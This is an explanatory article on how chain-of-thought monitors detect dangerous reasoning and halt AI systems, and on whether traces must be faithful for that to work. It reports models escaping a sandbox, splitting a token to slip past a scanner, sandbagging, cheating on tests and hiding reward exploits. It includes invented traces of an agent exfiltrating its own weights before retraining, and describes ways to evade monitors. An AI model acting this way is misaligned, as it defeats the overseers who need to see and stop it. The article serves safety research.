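# What a chain of thought must reveal for a monitor to halt an AI system

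## How a monitor stops a system by reading its reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of supervising AI systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. A separate program called a monitor, usually another language model, reads that writing and looks for signs of danger, such as a plan to get around a security control. A halting mechanism combines the monitor with something that can pause or end the system's work.

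Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought must reveal for a monitor that can halt the system to be worth having. Some argue that the monitor only needs to catch a high share of the dangerous reasoning, and that it hardly matters whether the chain of thought is a full or accurate account of how the system reached its decision. Critics reply that a system can leave the dangerous reasoning out, and that the monitor will then fail to halt it when it should.

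### Why a model writes down its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers or acts. This working is called its chain of thought, or trace. Older chatbots also wrote one when a user told them to "think step by step", but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that, unlike a reasoning model's trace, that text was ordinary output and had to be as helpful and harmless as the rest of what the chatbot wrote.

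*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, a design in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result that forms in the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. So a calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows has to pass through the text at some point. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and a monitor can rely much less on that reasoning.

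Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The reward usually depends on the final result, such as whether code passes its tests, so the model's reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. As Korbak and colleagues note, the reasoning may therefore contain things that training penalizes in an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

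Developers could reward the trace as well, and some methods do, but this may teach the model to hide its intentions. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues report that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" kept cheating but no longer revealed its intention in its trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since asked developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) not to train traces to "look nice", all else equal.

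That work of March 2025 also did much to introduce the idea of trace monitoring. OpenAI used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model, read the traces and actions of a reasoning model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o flagged attempts to subvert the tests, which were often easy to spot because the trace contained phrases like "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller groups, published their position paper in July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among its endorsers. They argue that trace monitoring misses some misbehaviour, like every other known method of oversight, and deserves investment alongside those methods. They also call it fragile, since a change in training or model design could take it away, and they ask developers to measure how well monitors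 can read each model, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, concludes from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

### From trace to stop

An agent is a model that acts through software tools. An agent working on a code repository, for example, writes some reasoning, edits a file, looks at the result and writes more reasoning.

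Someone first has to decide which kinds of reasoning are forbidden and therefore grounds for a stop, such as a plan to switch off a safeguard or to use a password that the user never provided. The developer writes this rule into the monitor's instructions. As the agent works, the monitor receives its reasoning trace and returns a score, perhaps from 0 to 100. The score only has to be higher for dangerous traces than for harmless ones, so it need not be a probability. The stopping mechanism compares the score with a threshold and responds if the score reaches it. A developer can set several thresholds so that, for example, a score of 40 adds a note to a file and a score of 90 suspends the work.

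In practice the monitor usually gets more than the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares monitors that see only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. According to the study, OpenAI generally uses the full view. This makes the evidence slightly harder to interpret, because when a monitor with the full view catches an agent stealing a password, the command may have revealed the theft rather than the reasoning.

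An agent normally writes out its plan in the reasoning trace before acting on it, which gives a monitor time to score the plan and prevent harm. But the monitor gets the full benefit of that time only if the agent has to wait for a score before each action. If the agent keeps acting while the monitor is still scoring, a stop prevents only later steps, and the first harmful one may already have happened.

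### Log, alert, pause, terminate

The mildest response is to log the flag and let the work continue. Developers can then use the log to see whether a model is getting worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) counts monitoring during training and deployment among the company's ways of measuring how its models behave.

When a monitor raises an alert, a person decides what to do. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives an example from September 2026, in which a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. A monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system's several layers. An alert may not lead to a stop if the responder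 is unsure or busy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a rule for this. If an alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and the responsible teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

A pause suspends the work so that it can resume later, whereas termination ends it permanently. If a false alarm triggered the pause, the user loses little more than some time.

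OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a switch in November 2026 for stopping jobs across the company's research systems. Raj (2026) explains the sequence in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identity number when it starts. The job sends this number with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and the model produces nothing more for it. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered and changes too often to hold a critical protection. If Control Room goes down, every request for output fails, so jobs stop instead of running unsupervised.

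The switch takes up to 35 seconds from the decision to stop, because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. This doesn't include the time the monitor takes to detect a problem, which in the September case was much longer.

### A monitor that pauses long sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the clearest public example of a monitor that pauses a model. The company had been giving staff limited access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) so that it could post them to a public website.

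Another episode shows why OpenAI wanted a monitor that looks at more than single actions. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the computer that graded the task. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running, so that the whole string never appeared where the scanner could find it. Each step could pass as ordinary programming. The purpose was clear only from the sequence of steps and from what the model wrote. In both its comments to the user and its reasoning traces, the model stated that the steps were meant to get around the scanner.

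OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI says the monitor reviews "the entire trajectory" but doesn't list what that includes. Guan and colleagues use the phrase to mean both the trace and the actions, and OpenAI probably does too.

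To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI published no counts and a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so the share of dangerous sessions that would get through is unknown. The "low severity" rating is also questionable for one of the misses, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It called the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

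### Faithfulness and monitorability

It was clear that the model in the token episode should be stopped, even without knowing how it really arrived at its plan. This illustrates the difference between faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace represents the process that produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of the system's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm, from what the monitor observes.

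Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow database job finish sooner and tells it to leave the backups alone. The agent writes this invented trace:

> The job is slow because the nightly backup locks the table. I'm not supposed to touch backups. I'll switch the backup off, run the job, and switch it on again before anyone checks.

Now suppose the explanation is wrong. The lock had no influence on the choice. Examples in the training data had made the model likely to switch off backups whenever a database was slow, and the talk of locks is a rationalisation. The trace is then unfaithful about the reason, but a monitor can still use it to predict that the agent is about to disobey instructions by disabling a safeguard, and then conceal it. The trace is therefore monitorable for that property, and the monitor can stop the agent just as well as if the explanation were true.

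Suppose instead that the explanation is correct, but the trace ends after its first sentence and the agent switches the backup off anyway. Everything in the trace is true, but a monitor that reads only the trace has nothing to flag, because the trace omits the only part of the reasoning that the monitor could have used to halt the agent. The omission makes the trace a less faithful account of the whole decision, but a test that checked only the stated reason could well miss it.

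Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes faithful output in French for a monitor that does not understand French. The output may contain all the information, but the monitor cannot use it. A better monitor can therefore raise monitorability with no change in the model. A more forthcoming trace can also raise it. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model that states its intention to cheat more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

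### Counting what the monitor catches

Judging whether a monitor is good enough requires counting its results. For example, a hypothetical monitor with a fixed threshold might read 1,000 sessions, 20 of which are actually dangerous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The other two are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 18 of 67, or about 27%.

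People easily confuse recall with precision, and the gap can be wide. This monitor catches nine dangerous sessions in ten, yet nearly three of every four alarms are false. The cause is the base rate: 5% of a very large group of harmless sessions outnumbers 90% of a very small group of dangerous ones. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

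The same monitor would have a precision of about 3.5% if only 2 sessions in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 82% if 200 were. Its recall would stay at 90%.

For this reason, when Guan and colleagues compare models, they avoid scores that shift with the base rate. They multiply recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The monitor in the table gets 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. One that guesses at random gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero despite its perfect recall.

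Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The monitor might then catch 19 of the 20 dangerous sessions instead of 18, but flag 147 harmless ones instead of 49. The extra false alarms are hard to justify unless the additional session caught would have been a catastrophe.

In real use, nobody sees the whole table. The operator can investigate the 67 flagged sessions to calculate precision, but the two misses are unmarked among the 933 sessions that weren't flagged. Most estimates of recall therefore come from experiments where the researchers know the right answer beforehand. Guan and colleagues, for example, give a model a coding task that has no honest solution. If the code passes its tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them, and the researchers can check whether the monitor flagged it.

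## The case that catching dangerous reasoning is enough

Harm can get through only in the 20 dangerous sessions, the top row of that table. People who think a halting mechanism can work without faithful traces argue that if the monitor flags nearly every dangerous session in time, it doesn't matter how accurate the traces are in the other 980. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns this into an argument with two parts that developers can test separately.

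### Schulz's two-part safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. The easiest kind to make is an inability case, in which developers argue that the system couldn't cause one even if it tried. Developers have mostly relied on these cases so far, but Schulz expects them to stop working as models become more capable. In a control case, developers accept that the system has the ability and argue that something would stop it.

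The obvious way to build a control case on traces is to look for signs of a bad goal and to treat their absence as good news. Schulz thinks the evidence is against this, because a model's answer can depend on things that its trace never mentions, and the trace can be a story made up afterwards. He relies instead on a distinction from Scott Emmons and colleagues. Sometimes a model needs the written reasoning to reach its result, and sometimes it could have reached the same result without it. Schulz trusts the trace only where the model needs it. His safety case makes two claims:

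1. Without its trace, the model cannot cause the catastrophe.
2. If the model uses its trace for reasoning that would enable the catastrophe, the monitor catches it.

Schulz's example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to a computer outside its developer's control. The model would probably have to find the weights, obtain a credential that can read them, find a network route out, and move a very large amount of data without setting off an alarm. Each step depends on what the model learned in the one before. Schulz thinks a model probably can't do all this "in a single forward pass", meaning one trip through its layers, so it has to write down its progress. A monitor that flags any reasoning about exfiltration could then catch the attempt.

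To test the first claim, evaluators give the model the usual dangerous-capability tests but take away its trace. The model can still reason in its reply, which would make it look too capable without a trace, so Schulz suggests limiting replies to a few tokens, a single letter, or code without comments. The test can also make the model look too weak. Some models do better when they can produce meaningless filler tokens, because each extra token gives them more computation, so evaluators should allow filler and perhaps train the model to use it. The model might also underperform on purpose, so Schulz suggests fine-tuning it on correct answers. He hypothesizes that current models can't hide an ability from that kind of training, but says this still needs testing.

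For the second claim, Schulz wants evaluators to help the model evade the monitor. They would tell it how the monitoring works, suggest ways to hide its reasoning, give it unmonitored space to plan a code, and search automatically for prompts that get its reasoning past the monitor. If any prompt succeeds, he would assume that the model can evade the monitor in deployment too. This standard is strict, but a widely used model will probably come across descriptions of such methods, including research papers on them.

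Even if both claims hold, they cover only self-exfiltration. A developer would need similar arguments for every other catastrophe the model might cause, and a different kind of argument for any route that doesn't involve readable reasoning.

### Recall with a deadline

Call an episode dangerous, *D*, if it would end in harm without an intervention. Let *T*<sub>flag</sub> be the time of the monitor's first flag (infinite if it never flags), *s* the time it takes to stop the system after a flag, and *T*<sub>harm</sub> the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The halting mechanism then needs

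P(*T*<sub>flag</sub> + *s* < *T*<sub>harm</sub> | *D*) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the share of dangerous episodes that the developer is willing to let through. For a catastrophe, ε has to be very small.

This measure is recall, but it counts only flags raised early enough to prevent harm. If three of the 18 correct flags in the earlier table had come too late, recall would still have been 90%, but the monitor would have prevented harm in only 15 of the 20 dangerous sessions, or 75%.

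The probability is conditional on *D*, so the requirement doesn't constrain traces in harmless episodes. A high false-positive rate can make the mechanism impractical to run, but it doesn't let any harm through.

A trace can be irrelevant, padded or invented without changing the chance that a monitor would catch the same model planning to steal its weights. A model might discuss the history of paprika while translating a recipe, check a date five times when it had the right answer after the first check, or write that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59, although it got the sum by some other process inside its layers. These traces would be a problem for someone who wanted to understand the model. Schulz accepts irrelevant reasoning, and also silent reasoning on harmless tasks, since the tests without a trace are meant to show how much a model can do silently.

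Schulz's first claim answers the worry that a model which makes up its reasoning about a sum will also make up its reasoning about a theft. The model can invent an explanation of the sum because it didn't need the trace to add the numbers. If it does need the trace to steal the weights, it can't steal them with a trace that contains only invented reasoning. It could write the invented reasoning alongside the real reasoning, but the real reasoning would still be there for the monitor to find. This answer is only as strong as the evidence that the model needs its trace.

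This view still requires the trace to be partly faithful. When a model's reasoning is dangerous, enough of that reasoning has to appear in the trace for the monitor to recognise it. The rest of the trace can be wrong or incomplete.

### Why full faithfulness may be too high a bar

Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is unnecessary "for most practical purposes". A trace leaves out much of the model's computation, but so does any other partial record, such as a list of the model's actions or the activations in one layer. They would judge all of these records by their monitorability.

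This standard is also easier to test. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, points out that researchers can compare a prediction about a model's behaviour with what the model then does. They can't check whether a trace matches the model's true reasoning, because nobody can yet read that reasoning directly.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper treats the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses when it has to remember things or plan. The trace should therefore be most informative when the model needs the scratchpad for the behaviour in question, whether or not the trace is an honest account of everything else.

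METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, together with a clue that leaked the answer. Using the clue stood in for harmful reasoning. What METR calls strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while relaxed faithfulness only requires the trace to contain every major step of the reasoning. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7 to get 23. The trace fails the strict test because the dream is a lie, but it passes the relaxed one because it contains the whole calculation. If the model had only attributed 23 to divine inspiration, the trace would have failed both tests.

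METR then gave the traces to another model, which had to work out whether each answer came from a clue without seeing the clue. It detected nearly all clue use, even with clues so easy that the models often didn't mention them. This is good evidence that a monitor can work with an unfaithful trace. But METR calls clue use a "rather strained" stand-in for dangerous behaviour, and its prompts told the models to use the clues. METR also expects that simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic influence the review of a CV, may leave nothing in the trace to detect.

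Guan and colleagues explain what developers should measure, but METR's argument is more useful for a halting mechanism because it gives a reason to expect the dangerous reasoning to appear in the trace.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that the same traces can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. They told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and another model judged whether this had swayed it. The judge was right in all 22 cases. But seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed, and the researchers could not establish that the traces reflected what had happened there. They conclude that a university could use such a monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these, but should not show students the traces as an account of how the model reached its answers.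 This supports the separation Schulz needs, but it is weak evidence for reading traces, because a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

### Topic, plan or intention

How much a trace has to reveal also depends on what the monitor is told to stop. Consider an invented agent that is fixing a failed backup on the computers that hold its own weights:

> The backup failed because the disk is full. The biggest folder holds my own model weights, which mustn't leave this cluster. But the backup key would also work on an outside server, and files under 2 GB don't set off the traffic alert. They retrain me on Monday, and a copy outside would stay as it is. I'll split the folder first, then send the pieces overnight and clear the log.

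A topic rule stops the agent if it reasons about weights leaving the cluster, which it first does in the third sentence. A plan rule stops the agent once it has laid out steps that would get the weights out, which happens at "So: split the folder". An intention rule stops the agent only when it decides to go ahead, in the last sentence.

All three rules stop this agent before it sends anything. They come apart if the trace or the agent's behaviour is slightly different.

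| What the agent writes and does | Topic rule | Plan rule | Intention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the trace above and starts to send the weights | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Writes the first three sentences, then deletes old temporary files | False alarm | Lets it continue | Lets it continue |
| Writes the steps, then "No, I'll report the gap in the alert", and reports it | False alarm | False alarm | Lets it continue |
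| Writes the steps, then "No, I'll report the gap in the alert", and starts to send the weights | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |

The topic rule only requires the subject to be visible, whether or not the agent's reasons are true and whether or not it has reached a decision. But the rule also stops an agent that mentions the weights in order to leave them alone, and it would be nearly useless for an agent whose job is to protect them.

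The plan rule requires more of the trace, because the steps have to be in it and the monitor has to recognize what they would accomplish together. But the agent has a reason to get the steps right, because if it writes down the wrong file size, it will set off the traffic alert. The agent uses the plan to do the work, as one would expect from METR's description of the trace as a tool.

A statement of intention does no such work. In the last two rows of the table the agent writes exactly the same trace, and then reports the gap in one case and sends the weights in the other. A monitor that reads only the trace can't tell them apart. The plan rule accepts a false alarm in the harmless case in order to stop the dangerous one, while the intention rule takes the agent at its word. It therefore works only if the agent states its decisions truthfully, and that brings part of faithfulness back. (A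 monitor that also sees the agent's actions might notice when it begins to split the folder.)

Real traces show both considering and deciding. In one test, Guan and colleagues told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. The model thought about giving a wrong answer on purpose and ended with "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." An intention rule would have caught this. In another trace, from a coding task with no honest solution, a model considered a trick and called it "arguably cheating". The lines that Guan and colleagues quote from that trace contain no decision, so they would not have been enough to trigger a strict intention rule.

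Schulz's self-exfiltration monitor flags reasoning about exfiltration, which is close to a topic rule. His claim that the trace needn't be fully faithful is strongest for this monitor. He also describes monitors that look for thoughts "pointing toward a misaligned goal". These depend much more on the model revealing its real aims, and when discussing them, he warns against reading too much into what a trace leaves out.

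When a model sandbags, or deliberately fails a test of its abilities, the wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and only the reason for them is worrying. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats sandbagging as a question of influence (why a model did something), as distinct from process (which steps it took or which topics it considered) and outcome (what its output is like). Topic and plan rules are mostly about process, but a rule against sandbagging has to detect influence, and the evidence there is less encouraging. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that the model could not have reached without its trace, yet the traces almost never mentioned that influence. Diagnosis is very different from sabotage, and the experiments used open models from the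 Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, but the result still counts against relying on a trace to reveal a motive.

### What has to hold for the stop to work

With a topic or plan rule, the argument depends on five conditions holding in nearly every dangerous episode. The model needs the dangerous reasoning, writes it down, and writes it in a form the monitor can read. The monitor then flags it, and does so early enough for someone or something to act.

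Saying that a model needs its reasoning trace for a task is too loose, because it may need the trace for only part of the task. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that must convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. It may need its trace for the conversion but take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, so a monitor that looks for the influence of age may find nothing. They hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable only when the model must devote many consecutive passes mainly to the thing being monitored.

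Stealing weights from scratch probably meets that standard, but a small piece of sabotage within a long, honest job may not. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up backups. By the end of the day, its trace legitimately contains the location of the weights, a working key and a route through the network. To steal the weights, the agent only has to enter the wrong destination. Schulz's tests remove the trace or replace it with filler, so a model could fail all of them and still be able to steal the weights this way. The tests should also include traces full of honest work on a related task.

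Developers can sometimes make misbehaviour hard enough that the model has to reason about it in its chain of thought. For example, METR suggests questioning two copies of a model separately. One copy may be able to lie without writing out its reasoning, but two copies would have to arrive at the same lie, which is harder.

This case depends on the model writing its reasoning down, which it might not do if developers adopt designs that pass internal activations instead of words from one step to the next. Schulz would accept such a design only if another system could translate the activations into something a monitor can read. Even when the model does reason in words, the monitor may receive only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation and changes of mind, which a monitor applying an intention rule needs to see to tell whether the model is considering an action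 or has decided on it.

Written reasoning can also be unreadable. Schulz describes traces that drift into a private language, hide a second meaning in ordinary text, or use concepts that no human has. Hidden meaning is the worst of these for a halting mechanism, because the trace looks normal and nothing in it would trigger an alarm.

A readable trace is of little use to a monitor that can't judge it. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade other models' security analyses of code as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the reference answer provided. On one model's analyses, the graders chose the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have scored 53%. All three once accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened. Grading an analysis is harder than detecting that an agent is discussing its own weights, so this result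 is weak evidence about topic rules. It is more worrying for a plan rule, because the monitor may have to work out whether a series of technical steps would do harm.

How early a monitor must flag a plan depends on the danger. Sending a large set of weights in small pieces takes hours, so a monitor that reacts to the plan has plenty of time, even if its stop takes 35 seconds to work, as OpenAI's can. Deleting a database takes one command, which the agent might run a second after thinking of it. Even a monitor that never misses would be too late, unless the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision before acting.

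## The case against relying on written reasoning to stop a system

Under Schulz's argument, a trace can be wrong about almost anything except the dangerous reasoning. Some critics doubt that a model that omits its reasons elsewhere will reliably write down the dangerous ones, and the monitor may miss whatever the model omits. Others think the argument relies too heavily on the trace. They would use the trace as an alarm and rely for protection on a well-behaved model with access to little that it could damage.

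### What the hint experiments found

The main evidence that models leave out their reasons comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. The prompts contained worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it. Both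 models were older chatbots, so the experiment couldn't show whether reasoning models would do the same.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. They added six kinds of hints to questions from two standard knowledge tests, including a user's opinion about the answer and a block of data about the question that listed the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that traces that omitted a hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

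Chen and colleagues also looked at reward exploits, where a model learns during training that using a hint earns it a higher reward. Young reports that the models disclosed the exploit less than 2% of the time, but he gives the figure in one sentence of background, so it is safer to read it as "hardly ever" than as a precise rate. Even so, it is the most worrying of these results for a halting mechanism, because trace monitors are supposed to catch cheating for reward.

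The design of the experiments may explain some of the apparent concealment. METR repeated a closely related Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within error, but pointed out that a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. It might also get a question wrong on the first attempt and solve it on the second. In both cases the experiment would count an honest trace as one that hides a hint. Anthropic later tried to correct for guessing, but METR doubts that the correction always works.

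Disclosure also varies widely between models, so 25% should not be treated as a fixed rate. Young used the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Overall disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

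Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may matter even more. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A harmful hint in a logic puzzle is presumably just a misleading one, and a model that objects to it has no reason to conceal it. The experiment therefore may not show that models generally mention the influences they regard as bad, a habit that would give a monitor most of what it needs even if they left out the rest.

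### How an omission becomes a miss

The argument against setting faithfulness aside is easiest to see if recall is split into its parts. Let *d* be the share of dangerous episodes in which the trace states the forbidden reasoning, and *q* the share of those that the monitor flags. Let *u* be the share it flags among the other dangerous episodes, where it has to go by indirect signs. Then

recall = *dq* + (1 − *d*)*u*.

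Suppose a model states its forbidden reasoning in only 25% of dangerous episodes, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. A monitor that flags all of those episodes and none of the other dangerous ones has a recall of 25%. To reach 90%, it would also have to flag about 87% of the others. A better monitor can detect more episodes of both kinds, but how often the reasoning is stated depends on the model.

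So a developer who claims high recall is also claiming that the model is usually honest in its reasoning, or that the monitor can catch it when it isn't. The hint experiments show that a developer can't assume *d* is close to 1 for sabotage or theft, though they didn't measure it for either.

METR's detector caught clue use even when the traces never acknowledged it, which suggests that *u* can be high as well. Part of this success probably came from the task. The maths problem was very hard and the trace contained no real solution to it, so the missing work was itself evidence of clue use. A monitor wouldn't have that evidence against an agent that spends all day setting up backups and then enters the wrong destination, because the trace would contain all the honest work.

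### A trace is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues think omissions are what one should expect from these models. Their paper, first published in July 2025, argues that people mistake traces for explanations because they read like explanations. To be a faithful explanation, they argue, a trace has to meet four conditions:

- Each step matters to the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would tend to change the result.
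- The answer depends on the written steps, and the model didn't reach it for some other reason and justify it afterwards.
- The trace includes every important cause of the answer.
- The steps meet the normal standards of good reasoning, such as logic.

Critics would accept a chain of thought that gave a simplified account of the network's calculations, as long as it included the causes that mattered.

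Real traces fail these conditions in different ways. A model working out the perimeter of a triangle might calculate the longest side as 16, then add the correct value, 13, without mentioning the mistake. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done something it didn't write down. In another case, which Barez and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4 and wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

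The second case is much worse for a monitor because the trigonometry trace looks like ordinary mathematics throughout, whereas anyone who checks the working in the triangle problem can see the slip.

Barez and colleagues attribute the problem to the way Transformers compute. Many parts of the network work on a problem at the same time, whereas a trace is a single sequence of text. The network may also have several routes to one answer. For the square root of 144, it might retrieve a memorised answer, calculate it and match the problem to a similar one, all at once. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from such a trace, the model still answered 12. A trace that describes one route can therefore leave out the one that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger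 ones because the basic design is the same.

In a survey that used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, 21.7% of the papers relied on the trace as a true account of the model's computation. That figure includes the 3.1% of papers that relied on it for safety purposes, such as human oversight or detecting deception.

Barez and colleagues still recommend that developers use traces for monitoring, and they accept that a monitor can benefit from an unfaithful trace "as long as some information about malicious intent is verbalised". Schulz's position is close to this, but Schulz tries to prove that the trace will contain the information for a particular catastrophe, while Barez and colleagues warn against assuming it will. Their argument counts most against an intention rule, which accepts the model's own account of its decision as true.

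Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that it is a mistake to read the incomplete traces in the hint experiments as false. Any short account of a network's computation must omit some of it, and a trace that omits the hint may still describe other reasoning that mattered. They gave three small models different kinds of hints and found, like earlier researchers, that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then sampled 128 traces for each question, reasoning that if a model omits a hint only because it has to be selective, some of the traces should mention it.

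Extra attempts helped to reveal one kind of hint. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, Google's Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the hint was hidden in data about the question or in a pattern of black squares.

This is a fair defence of traces as explanations, but it doesn't help much with stopping a system. A monitor reads the one trace the agent writes as it works, and can't wait for 15 others in case one of them reveals more. If the dangerous reason is missing, the monitor can't see it, whether the trace is false or merely incomplete. Repeated sampling would be more useful before deployment, when developers could run the same situation many times and look for reasons that appear only occasionally.

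### The reply that hints are too easy

A stronger reply is that a model can use a hint without writing anything down. If the prompt says that the answer is A, the model can use that in a single pass through its layers, and writing about it would waste tokens. METR checked three of the Anthropic hints and found that every model it tested could use them this way. When clues were too hard to use without writing, the traces almost always showed the steps. On this view, the hint experiments involve reasoning too simple to need a trace, unlike a plan to steal a model's weights.

 

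Some dangerous acts, unlike stealing weights, need no more thought than taking a hint does. An agent can enter the wrong server address, delete a file, or choose a wrong answer in a test of its abilities without writing out a plan. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that trace monitoring will fail to catch harms that don't require complex reasoning. Even when a task is hard, the motive may take little reasoning, so the model may have to write out how to do the task but not why, as in the medical diagnoses.

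*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A long trace therefore does not prove that the model needed to write it, and a monitor reading it may see very little of the reasoning that led to the decision.

The reply therefore works for catastrophes that take a lot of planning, provided the developer has shown that the model can't do that planning without writing it out. It doesn't work for a general rule against sabotage, because such a rule also covers easy acts.

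### Reading the trace after a stop

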